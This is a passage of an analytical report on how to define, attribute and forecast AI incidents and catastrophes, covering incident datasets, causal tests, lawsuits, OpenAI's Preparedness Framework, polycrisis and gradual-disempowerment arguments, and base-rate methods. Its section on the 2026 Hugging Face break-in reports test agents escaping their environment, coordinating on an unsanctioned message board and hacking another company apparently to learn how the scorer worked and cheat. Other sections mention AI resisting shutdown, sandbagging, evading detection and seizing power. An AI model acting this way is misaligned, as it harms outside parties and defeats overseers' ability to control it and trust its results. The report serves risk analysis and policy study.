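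Deliberate harm was also common among the 499 generative AI incidents (those involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video) coded by Li and colleagues. Malicious use played a part in 198 of them, and hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, played a part in 56. Most incidents harmed people or groups who had not used the system, such as the subjects of fake pornography or voters who saw a faked video of a politician. A definition limited to harm to an AI product's users would leave out most of these cases. It might exclude fewer incidents involving other kinds of AI, because an earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents, cited by Li and colleagues, found that the person harmed was usually the one using the system.

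The 499 incidents provide little direct evidence about catastrophes. Only five involved loss of life. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, the researchers coded the worst plausible outcome, so some recorded harms may never have happened. They also warn that they can rarely establish from news reports what caused the harm, and that sensational stories, such as those about deepfakes, probably get too much coverage.

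### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat.

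This was one incident lasting about two and a half days if incidents are counted by attack, but it may have been part of something much longer if they are counted by underlying cause. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving each other unsanctioned messages since May and had caused an outage in one of its internal services in early July. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the same investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and notes that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

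California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these were occasions when OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, so the penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Each defendant would pay $200,000 if every loss of control counted as one, or $1.75 million if each of the 700 attacking agents did.

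The break-in easily passes the first three causal tests, since the agents carried it out themselves. It is debatable whether AI was the principal cause. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both accounts can be true, because the attack depended on both the company's decisions and the agents' actions.

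The malfunction test is also hard to apply. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, but the agents were very good at hacking, the skill being evaluated. The break-in counts as a malfunction if the term includes pursuing a goal by forbidden means, but might not if it only covers errors.

The answer also depended on when the question was asked. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which model they used or who was behind them. A judge applying the malfunction test that day could not have ruled out human attackers. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

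The break-in probably falls far short of the usual severity thresholds, though the full damage is unclear. Hugging Face initially reported access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials. It found no tampering with the public models it hosts and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI later found that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Greenblatt notes that the investigation did not cover the extent of the security compromise.

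### The autumn rise in cyberattacks

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* quotes the NCSC's statement that some services had gone down and some systems had been breached. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

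These attacks meet the first test, and many probably meet the second. The "but for" test is hard to apply because people could have found the same weaknesses without AI. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes the centre's warning that AI tools can find within minutes a flaw that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. So an attack in October may have depended on AI even if someone would have broken into the same system by 2029 without it. The attacks generally fail the two strictest tests because criminals started them on purpose and the tools did what the criminals wanted.

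The British figures don't show how much damage AI added. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in its latest reporting year and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. But that year ended on 31 August, just before the rise. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* gives the centre's estimate that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year. That total would exceed SB 53's threshold many times over if a single AI-caused incident accounted for all of it, but it covers all attacks, with or without AI.

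Japan has more detailed numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to a government commission, and Jiji Press's *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* gives 212 reports for July, 235 for August, 303 for September and 830 for the first 16 days of October. These figures exclude banks and telecoms companies. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* puts the total since April at 2,094, which leaves an average of about 171 a month for April to June. *Double Trouble* also reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but this is weaker than evidence about each case.

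The October jump may be partly due to counting each company's report separately, even when many stem from one attack. IDC Frontier was attacked on 7 October, and companies have three to five days to report a leak. If all 495 affected customers had filed a report, they would account for 60% of the month's 830 reports. Far fewer may have filed, because IDC Frontier found no sign that the attackers had copied data from the servers. Another count, which the *Financial Times*, as reported by TRT Haber, attributes to Japan's MM Research Institute, found only 193 cyber incidents in October, though that was still more than twice September's figure.

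The leaks since April involved about 260 million people, more than twice Japan's population, so the figure must count many people more than once. Four of the October leaks each affected more than 10 million people. Typical severity thresholds are set in deaths or financial losses, so counting the people whose email addresses or other data leaked doesn't show whether any of the leaks would pass one.

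### Deaths in lawsuits against chatbot makers

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT aided "deadly rampages" and drove vulnerable people to suicide (SiliconANGLE, 2026). State officials have also alleged that the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and where to find crowds (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Private plaintiffs have made similar claims, including in a 2025 suit alleging that the chatbot guided a teenager to suicide.

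The deaths happened at different times and places, except where one attacker killed several people. A single-incident rule would therefore exclude most of them, even if the total were large. A common-cause rule could group deaths that came from one flaw in one model, but not deaths whose only connection is that the person used a chatbot.

The loosest causal test counts any death in which records show relevant use of a chatbot, so it would also count many coincidences. About 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If a tenth of them had used a chatbot in the month before they died, a test based only on use would count 70,000 deaths a year, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

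The plaintiffs' allegations are closer to material contribution, which they still have to prove. The "but for" test is harder to meet, especially when a gunman asked for information he could have found with a search engine. AI is unlikely to be the principal cause of a shooting that a person planned. Encouraging a suicidal user might count as a malfunction if the chatbot's developer had meant it to discourage self-harm, but correctly answering a question about ammunition would not.

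In its suit over a mass school shooting, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If that failure contributed to the deaths, a company decision was at least partly the cause, and a definition would have to state whether such decisions count as part of the AI system.

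Court rulings may not settle these questions. Florida's suit alleges deceptive trade practices as well as negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026), so the state could win on deception without any court finding that ChatGPT caused a death. Counting lawsuits wouldn't give the number of deaths, because one suit can cover several deaths and many families never sue.

| Test | Hugging Face break-in | Autumn cyberattacks | Deaths in lawsuits |
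|---|---|---|---|
| Implicated | Yes | Yes, if attackers used AI tools | Yes, if records show relevant use |
| Materially contributed | Yes | Often likely | Alleged |
| But for AI | Yes | Unclear for most single attacks | Unproven |
| Principal cause | Open to argument | Generally no | Unlikely for shootings, unproven for suicides |
| Malfunction without intent | Depends on the meaning of "malfunction" | No | Possible for some suicides, no for most shootings |

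### Attribution when AI is everywhere

All five tests become less useful as AI enters more ordinary work. If nearly every hospital, bank and criminal uses AI, nearly every harm passes the first test. The "but for" test becomes harder to pass, because it requires a comparison with a world without AI. Once every hospital uses an AI system to set drug doses, for example, there are no similar hospitals without one to compare death rates against.

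AI can also affect events that no AI system took part in. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that organisations seem to have caused a series of outages at Microsoft, in banking and in US air traffic control by rushing out software updates to stay ahead of AI-assisted attackers. Many people blamed AI for the outages. They might not have happened without AI, but a rule that requires a direct link to an AI system's behaviour would exclude them.

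A strict test can miss real harm even when the overall effect of AI is clear. Epidemiologists face this problem when a chemical makes a common disease more common, because they can often estimate the number of extra cases without knowing which patients they are. The share of cases due to the chemical is:

share = (observed cases − expected cases) / observed cases

As a simplifying assumption, if the recent spread of AI hacking tools explains the whole rise in Japanese reports, from 171 a month in April to June to 303 in September, then AI caused about 132 extra breaches in September, or 44% of that month's total. An analyst who knew nothing else about each case would give any single breach only a 44% chance of being one of them, so a test that required AI to be "more likely than not" a necessary cause would count none of the 303.

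For the first 16 days of October, the expected number is about 90 and the share is 89%. The same test would count all 830 breaches, including the 90 or so that would have happened anyway. Removing 495 reports for IDC Frontier would lower the share to about 73%, but the test would still count every remaining breach. The test therefore undercounts AI's effect when the effect is moderate and overcounts it when the effect is large. Estimating the extra cases directly avoids both errors, but it works only while there is still a period without much AI to compare with.

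The principal-cause test is likely to undercount AI incidents more as systems become more connected. For example, a blackout might kill 80 people after three AI systems, one forecasting demand, one trading electricity and one controlling the grid, each make a small mistake and an operator reacts too slowly. If none of the three contributed more than the operator, a test that requires one dominant AI system would exclude the blackout. A test based on the combined contribution of all the AI systems could include it.

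## Leaving out harms that are hard to predict

Some harms are very hard to forecast, even with a clear threshold, unit of counting and causal test. Many forecasts of AI risk cover deaths and financial losses from sudden events and leave out slower or vaguer harms, such as people losing influence over the institutions that govern them. Leaving these out can be sensible, but readers need to know the reason, because a harm omitted because nobody can estimate it probably needs more research, while one omitted as trivial needs no action.

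### Four reasons for leaving a harm out

| Reason | Example | What could bring the harm back in |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to predict | AI might raise or lower employment over twenty years | A model that has forecast well before |
| Hard to measure | Two judges can't agree on whether public trust has collapsed | An agreed indicator |
| Outside the analyst's authority | A state regulator has no power over the armed forces | A wider mandate |
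| Judged unimportant | A chatbot gives the wrong release date for a film | Evidence of more damage than the analyst assumed |

An exclusion is pragmatic if the harm is hard to predict or measure. The Early Warning Project leaves out wars between states for pragmatic reasons, citing a shortage of cases and staff. SB 53 leaves out lawful federal activity, but that probably has more to do with a state's limited authority.

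One analyst may have a practical reason to leave out a harm that another analyst could assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. That reason wouldn't apply to a government laboratory with the right clearances.

Being hard to predict is usually a weaker pragmatic reason for leaving out a harm than being hard to define. A forecaster who knows little about future unemployment can still publish a wide range, which can be checked later against official statistics. But if nobody can say what would count as a collapse of trust, no later evidence will settle a forecast of one.

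### What makes the usual candidates hard to forecast

Unemployment is easy to measure, but even the direction of AI's effect on it is uncertain. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes several opposing effects. Automation reduces the demand for workers in some tasks. It can also raise productivity, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do, and it can create new jobs, as computers created IT support. Even if employment recovers, workers may spend years without the skills for the new jobs. The forecaster has to estimate the net result of several large effects, so a small error in estimating any of them can turn a predicted rise in unemployment into a fall.

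A severity threshold measured in deaths makes unemployment even harder to include. One of the Samotsvety forecasters looked for excess deaths after major economic crises and found that the Great Depression might have increased life expectancy in the US. The collapse of the Soviet Union, which was only partly a financial crisis, led to an estimated 3 million excess deaths in Russia over ten years.

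Concentration of power can be measured in too many ways. An analyst could use the richest people's share of wealth, the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, or the number of countries able to build advanced models. These measures could move in different directions. For example, cheap downloadable models might spread access to AI while a few chip makers took most of the profits. Bales also thinks AI could weaken some governments and strengthen others. A coup would be much easier to recognise, but a forecast of coups would leave out power that people gained legally over twenty years.

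It is hard to estimate how much AI will damage shared knowledge. When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, studies had found language models roughly as persuasive as human writers. But disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to affect elections, and researchers still disagreed about how much it helped to tailor messages to individuals. AI can also help people detect false claims. To attribute an election result to AI, an analyst would have to know how people would have voted without it.

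Slow loss of human influence may have no date. A company's managers could hand decisions to AI one at a time, each time because the AI was cheaper or faster. Ten years later, the directors might still have the legal right to overrule it but almost never do so. Two judges could then disagree about whether the directors had lost control years ago or still had it.

Military use is hard to forecast because governments keep much of it secret and because its harm depends on whether wars happen. It also overlaps with other categories. In 2024, Samotsvety's forecasters gave a combined estimate of a 10% chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Individual estimates ranged from 1% to 40%. Some of that spread may come from how forecasters defined the category, since one counted wars fought with AI, while someone commenting on the same question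 doubted whether AI-caused wars belonged there. Civilian analysts may leave out military use because it is hard to forecast and because they often have no authority over military systems.

Forecasting the harm from interacting crises requires estimates that hardly anybody has. Bales discusses seven types of harm: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lost jobs and wages, and concentration of wealth and power. Seven types make 21 pairs and 120 combinations of two or more. An invented example shows how much the interaction within one pair can matter. Suppose that in a given year an attack on a power grid has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 1,000 people, and a disinformation campaign has a 20% chance and would kill 100. If both happened at once, 5,000 would die, because people would ignore emergency advice.

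| Assumption | Chance of both | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction: add the two separate forecasts | Not needed | 120 |
| The two are independent but worse together | 2% | 198 |
| Attackers often combine them | 6% | 354 |

The forecaster might have reasonable evidence for the 10% and the 20%. But the difference between 120 and 354 comes entirely from the chance that both occur and the death toll when they do, and there may be no data on either.

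### OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI has published explicit rules for which harms it prepares for. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company fully tracks an AI capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capability that closely track the potential for harm.
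- **Severe:** the harm could reach the company's threshold for severe harm.
- **Net new:** people could not achieve the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking skills, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

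The five criteria exclude harms for different reasons. OpenAI could exclude an enormous harm because it isn't "measurable", as well as harms that are too small to be "severe" by its own standard. "Net new" is closer to a causal test, since it depends on whether frontier AI makes a difference. A reader who knows only that OpenAI doesn't track a harm can't tell which reason applies. OpenAI adds that its wider safety work deals with many harms below the severity threshold.

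OpenAI's criterion also uses "measurable" in an unusual way, to refer to tests of a model before the harm occurs, whereas a forecaster needs to measure the harm afterwards. Unemployment would probably fail this criterion, because no test of a model closely tracks how many people will lose their jobs. A forecaster who borrowed the criterion unchanged would then exclude unemployment, even though it is one of the few societal harms with good statistics.

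The last criterion tends to exclude slow harms, but not all of them. A rise in unemployment that governments could offset with taxes and benefits would not meet it. A permanent loss of human influence could count as irremediable, however slowly it happened, but it would probably fail the measurability criterion.

Three areas currently meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI also has a list of "research categories" for capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria but might contribute to severe harm. It includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to underperform deliberately in tests, and to help with nuclear or radiological threats. This second list is useful because the company can work on measuring a risk without claiming that it can already measure it. But neither list includes unemployment,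 concentration of power or damage to shared knowledge.

### Clear questions and partial answers

The case for leaving out harms that are hard to predict is practical. One vaguely defined harm can make a whole forecasting question impossible to resolve, and therefore to score. Forecasters can use records of past outages and attacks to estimate future ones, but they have no similar records for a society in which AI makes most decisions. They also have limited time, and ten careful estimates may help a decision-maker more than forty hasty ones.

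The main objection is that analysts end up focusing on the harms with the best data, which may not be the most dangerous ones. This focus can reinforce itself, because a harm with good tests attracts research, the research produces better data, and the data justify more attention. OpenAI's governance framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), shows some signs of this. It covers the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, but OpenAI doesn't estimate probability and severity for harmful manipulation, as it does for the other three. It also leaves harmful manipulation out of its detailed tables, which set out three levels of capability for each of the other risks, and describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

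OpenAI justifies the omission partly by arguing that monitoring a model after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing it beforehand. That may well be the better way to prevent harm, but it leaves anyone who wants a total probability of severe harm without an estimate for one of the four risks.

The blogger thezvi makes a related objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that OpenAI's main framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The criticism is fair if people treat the framework as a complete account of AI risk, but weaker if they treat it as a list of things to test before releasing a model, since a company can't test for a danger it can't describe.

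Users often treat a partial forecast as a total. Suppose a ministry compares a 6% forecast for an AI catastrophe with an 8% forecast for a pandemic of similar severity and spends more on pandemics. If the AI forecast covers only half the ways AI could do that much harm, while the pandemic forecast covers nearly all such pandemics, the ministry may have ranked the two risks wrongly. A footnote listing the exclusions won't help if the ministry's summary contains only the two percentages.

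Readers can also mistake a change of method for a judgment about importance. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attributed the change to applying the five criteria, with persuasion handled by other policies. The revision also abolished the "low" and "medium" risk levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Outsiders couldn't look up a lower rating for manipulation, so they had to infer how serious OpenAI considered it.

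On balance, leaving out harms that are hard to predict is easier to defend in a single forecasting question than in a whole risk assessment. A question about deaths from cyberattacks is useful even though it omits all other harms. An assessment that claims to cover "catastrophic AI risk" needs at least a rough judgment about the harms it omits. MIT FutureTech's panel, for example, gave judgments on societal harms that have no base rate.

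### Catastrophes without a single event

Some harms are left out because they are hard to predict, but several researchers argue that these harms could add up to a catastrophe as bad as any sudden disaster.

Bales calls one such possibility a polycrisis. The argument is that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these harms will make each other much worse, and that the result will be bad enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe. Bales uses "catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dystopia. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the outset, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues a goal without limit. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a sudden leap to superintelligence.

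The second part carries most of the weight. Bales suggests four ways in which some harms could reduce a society's ability to deal with others:

- Unemployment and inequality create unrest and weaken governments.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience, as Covid did in Britain's health service.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
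- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong.

A weakened society could then reach catastrophe in several ways. A few people, companies or states might gain lasting control. Competing organisations might hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow targets such as profit or economic output. AI systems might also seize power, which would be easier if they already ran much of society and people were too divided to respond.

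Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks from AI. A decisive catastrophe happens abruptly, typically because a very powerful AI system escapes control. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Bales, who considers the two accounts complementary, notes that Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis and an openly speculative picture of the world in 2040.

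Most definitions in current use would exclude an accumulative catastrophe. The earlier incidents might each fall below a threshold of 50 deaths. The final shock might be a drought or a bank failure that had nothing to do with AI, so a causal test applied only to that event would exclude it too. A forecaster could therefore assign a high probability to this kind of collapse and a low one to a "catastrophic AI incident" without contradiction.

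In their 2025 argument about "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues say that governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and take part. If AI can do the work and make the decisions, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them. Each step could be legal and profitable, and no AI system would have to disobey anyone.

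These arguments have good replies. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, but they vote and have legal rights, and governments still pay them. People could also use AI to notice that they were losing influence and to organise against it. Defenders of the disempowerment argument can answer that pensioners still live in a state that depends on other people's labour, and that a country or company that gives up AI may lose to rivals that don't. No past society has had machines doing nearly all the work, so the disagreement is hard to settle with evidence.

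Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that AI could make governments more capable. He mostly sets these effects aside because the paper is meant to explore how things could go badly wrong, which he compares to NASA's practice of studying plausible failures before a mission. This is a reasonable way to find risks, but it can't produce a probability estimate, because the probability depends on helpful effects as much as harmful ones.

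The polycrisis argument also needs all three of its parts to hold, which lowers its probability. If a forecaster gave the first part 90%, the second 40% given the first, and the third 5% given both, the probability would be 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 1.8%. These figures are invented, and another forecaster could easily choose ones that give a result ten times higher or lower, but 1.8% is far from negligible for an outcome this bad. The arguments don't establish how likely slow catastrophes are, but they give analysts a good reason to name slow catastrophes when a forecast leaves them out.

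### Harms nobody has described

A harm can also be missing from a forecast because nobody has thought of it. *Dark Speculation*, a paper by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors, divides catastrophic events into three classes. Some have already happened. Others have only been imagined, but in enough detail to estimate their effects. The rest are, in the paper's phrase, known only to God. A forecaster who relies on history alone covers only the first class and tends to assume that the worst past disaster is about as bad as disasters can get.

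The model starts from a standard formula in insurance, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of events by then, and each Z is the loss from one event. Events arrive at random at a constant average rate, λ per year. The losses are independent of each other and of the number of events, and have the same average, ξ. The expected total loss is:

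E[X(t)] = λ × t × ξ

If an event happens once every ten years on average and causes an average loss of $20 billion, the expected loss over ten years is 0.1 × 10 × $20 billion = $20 billion. But an analyst can't estimate the average loss without some idea of what the event would be.

Carpenter's team proposes to supply that idea by having one group write scenarios and another group, of insurance underwriters, estimate them. The model is the US government's terrorism-insurance programme, which gives insurers a detailed description of a fictional attack and asks what it would cost them under various policies. For AI, the process would run in a loop:

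1. An agency writes a detailed account of one possible catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for real events that happen in the meantime.
4. The agency combines the estimates for observed and imagined events.
5. It publishes the scenario and the new total, then starts again with another scenario.

The scenario should normally include a point where a different decision would have prevented the loss, so that it is useful for prevention as well as for estimating risk. Another round of writing and assessing a scenario is worthwhile as long as the expected benefits, including better estimates and new ideas for prevention, outweigh the effort.

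Keeping the writers and underwriters separate is meant to limit exaggeration. A writer who has spent a month on a story about global collapse may start to find it likely, but an underwriter who reads it afterwards can give it a probability close to zero. This works only if the underwriters are sceptical enough. The paper also considers anxious underwriters, whose inflated estimates could lead a regulator to ban something for no good reason.

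The underwriters also have to turn the scenario into a rate. An event at a named street corner on a named morning has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so they have to estimate how often events of that general kind will happen. Two underwriters may disagree about which events are similar enough to count. The detail that helps them estimate the loss therefore makes it harder to decide which events the rate should cover.

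### What the speculation model shows and assumes

The main mathematical result compares an analyst who uses this process with one who doesn't. The analyst who doesn't speculate still notices some imagined risks by chance. If that analyst picks up a fraction π of the risk in each category k, the error in expected annual loss is:

bias = Σ (πₖ − 1) × λₖ × ξₖ

If a category has a 2% annual rate and an average loss of $50 billion, and the analyst picks up 30% of that loss, the bias is (0.3 − 1) × 0.02 × $50 billion = −$0.7 billion a year. The bias is always downward because π, the share the analyst picks up, is below 1 and losses can't be negative. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary. Speculation helps most in the early rounds, and it helps less if other analysts would have become better at spotting the risks anyway.

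This bias is measured against the speculating analyst's estimate, which may be wrong. The model assumes that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. Suppose instead that the true expected loss is $1 billion a year and the underwriters put it at $3 billion. The analyst who captures 30% of their figure gets $0.9 billion, which is much closer to the truth, but only by luck. *Dark Speculation* argues that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. That seems right for discovering risks, but it may not hold for estimating them.

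Carpenter's team acknowledges several other limitations. Real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, but the formula treats them as independent. A failure in one sector can spread to others. Scenario writers may favour dramatic stories or ones that resemble past events. An AI system that wanted to avoid detection might choose an action that nobody had written about, so some scenarios might have to stay secret. The team reports no trial of the full process for AI and suggests that the best way to test the idea is to try it.

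The most important limitation here is that the method estimates only sudden losses and leaves out slow harms. The full version of the model includes a term for gradual changes in risk, but the speculation process omits it by design. The method could therefore help an analyst discover a new kind of cyberattack and still miss a gradual loss of human influence, which people have already described at length.

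### Holding probability for everything else

Forecasters can't imagine every possible event, but they can use a residual category to assign a probability to the ones they haven't described. In 2024, for example, the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of a list of calamities would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. The list included a row called "the unexpected".

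| Calamity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| War | 23% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% |
| The unexpected | 21% |
| AI | 10% |
| Climate change | 2.5% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% |

The 21% combines four forecasters' estimates of 30%, 20%, 20% and 15%. One found it funny that the row was so high after the group had tried to list everything that could plausibly go wrong. Another worried that probabilistic reasoning breaks down when the right category is missing from the list.

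The 21% covers unlisted causes of every kind, so it isn't an estimate of unexpected harm from AI. An AI disaster that happened in a way nobody had foreseen would belong in the AI row, which has no list of pathways and so covers all of them. Part of the 21% may also be for dangers that people had imagined but not listed. The forecasters named several that they might have covered if they had had more energy, including famine and widespread civil disorder, and the definition of the 21% row appears to include these.

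OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had a dedicated workstream for finding "unknown unknowns" and adding them to its categories. That could reduce the number of unimagined harms, but it didn't provide an estimate of how much risk remained outside the categories in the meantime.

Surprises can also come from inside a listed category. OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity for years before its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Broad categories leave less for the residual to cover. For example, a forecaster who listed "cyberattacks involving AI" would have covered this incident, but not one who listed only "criminals use AI to hack companies".

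In a hypothetical forecast, an analyst lists three ways AI could cause a very large financial loss and adds a fourth row for everything else. Leaving out the fourth row would lower the expected loss.

| Pathway | Events per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.05 | $20 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Infrastructure failure | 0.04 | $10 billion | $0.4 billion |
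| Trading failure | 0.02 | $30 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Total of listed pathways | 0.11 | | $2.0 billion |
| Anything else | 0.02 | $50 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Total with residual | 0.13 | | $3.0 billion |

Leaving out the last pathway makes the expected loss a third too low, but it lowers the chance of at least one event in ten years only from 73%, or 1 − e^(−1.3), to 67%, or 1 − e^(−1.1). The effect on losses is larger because the analyst assumes that unlisted events cost more than listed ones, perhaps because nobody has prepared for them. If an unlisted event cost only as much as the average listed one, about $18 billion, leaving out the pathway would make the expected loss 15% too low.

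The analyst needs some basis for the 0.02. One approach, close to a suggestion from a Samotsvety forecaster, is to check how often past disasters would have surprised people. The analyst could take an old list of AI risks and find the share, u, of later serious incidents that it missed. The residual rate is then:

residual rate = listed rate × u / (1 − u)

If the old list missed 15% of incidents, the residual rate is 0.11 × 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.02 a year. This estimate is rough at best, because the missed incidents will mostly be small and new kinds of AI may produce surprises more often than old kinds did.

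Leaving out the residual amounts to estimating it at zero, and there is even less evidence for zero than for a positive estimate. Critics can reasonably object, though, that including it lets an analyst raise the total to any level without evidence. A sensible compromise is to report the residual separately, as a range. With a rate of 0.005 to 0.05 and the same average loss of $50 billion, it would add $0.25 billion to $2.5 billion a year. Readers who distrust the range can still use the $2.0 billion estimate for the listed pathways.

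A residual category for pathways is fairly easy to resolve because the other parts of the definition still apply. An event counts under "anything else" if it passes the severity threshold and the causal test but doesn't fit a listed pathway. This rule misses kinds of harm that the threshold doesn't measure. For example, if people slowly lost control of their governments without any deaths or fall in output, that loss wouldn't count under a threshold defined in deaths and dollars.

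## Estimating the frequency of events that have rarely or never happened

The choice of which harms to count determines how much past experience a forecaster can learn from. Counting every reported AI incident gives thousands of cases, most of them nothing like a catastrophe, while counting only AI events with a million deaths gives none.

### Broad and narrow classes

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the yearly rate of cyberattacks that kill at least 50 people. The counts below are invented and cover ten years. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, an estimate based on k events typically has a random error of about 1/√k of the rate.

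| Class of past events | Cases | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks that disrupted a hospital or utility | 400 | 5% |
| Those that led to at least one death | 9 | 33% |
| Those that led to at least 50 deaths | 0 | Cannot be calculated |

The first row gives a precise rate of 40 a year, but for the wrong event. To reach the target event, the forecaster has to multiply it by a share:

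rate of target event = rate of broad class × share of the class that meets the target definition

No attack in this record killed 50 people, so the record gives no direct estimate of the share that would. Counting a broader class of attacks makes their frequency easier to estimate, but this helps only if the forecaster can get the share from another source, such as the spread of death tolls in better-documented disasters.

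The cases in a narrow reference class are more similar to the event being forecast, but the forecaster has to decide what "similar" means. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used newly arrived intelligent species as one reference class for human extinction caused by superhuman AI. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived, so a class containing only humans gives 50%. Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. The average over 450 species of primate is 0.1%. All three estimates use the same extinctions, but they differ because superhuman AI might resemble humans in particular or intelligent animals in general, and we can't tell which from the fossil record.

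### Counting past catastrophes

The simplest method is to count past events and divide by the number of years. Historical lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters include 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. That is about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10% of humanity, the estimated rate is about 0.2% a year, or one every five centuries. If the rates stay constant, the chance of at least one event in ten years is:

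1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ = 18% for 1% of humanity

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰ = 2% for 10% of humanity

These counts also depend on the definition. One per cent of humanity was roughly 5 million people in 1500 and is about 82 million now. Covid-19 killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people, which falls below the 1% threshold but would pass a fixed threshold of 10 million deaths. Some of the early events might not reach that fixed threshold.

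The estimated rate also depends on the starting date. The number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Better record-keeping probably explains part of the increase. The decades since about 1960 have been unusually calm, so a count that began then would give a much lower rate.

All 11 events were epidemics, wars or famines. The 18% is therefore the chance of any catastrophe of that size, and a forecaster of AI catastrophes still has to decide how much AI adds to it. One reason to add little is that people have invented many powerful technologies since 1500, and none has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale. A reason to add more is that AI shares some features with the historical causes. It can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and AI systems may be able to coordinate in large groups, as armies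 do.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

When large events are too rare to count, a forecaster can study smaller ones and extend the pattern. Death tolls from wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks have "heavy tails", which means that extremely large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. A common formula for such a tail is the power law:

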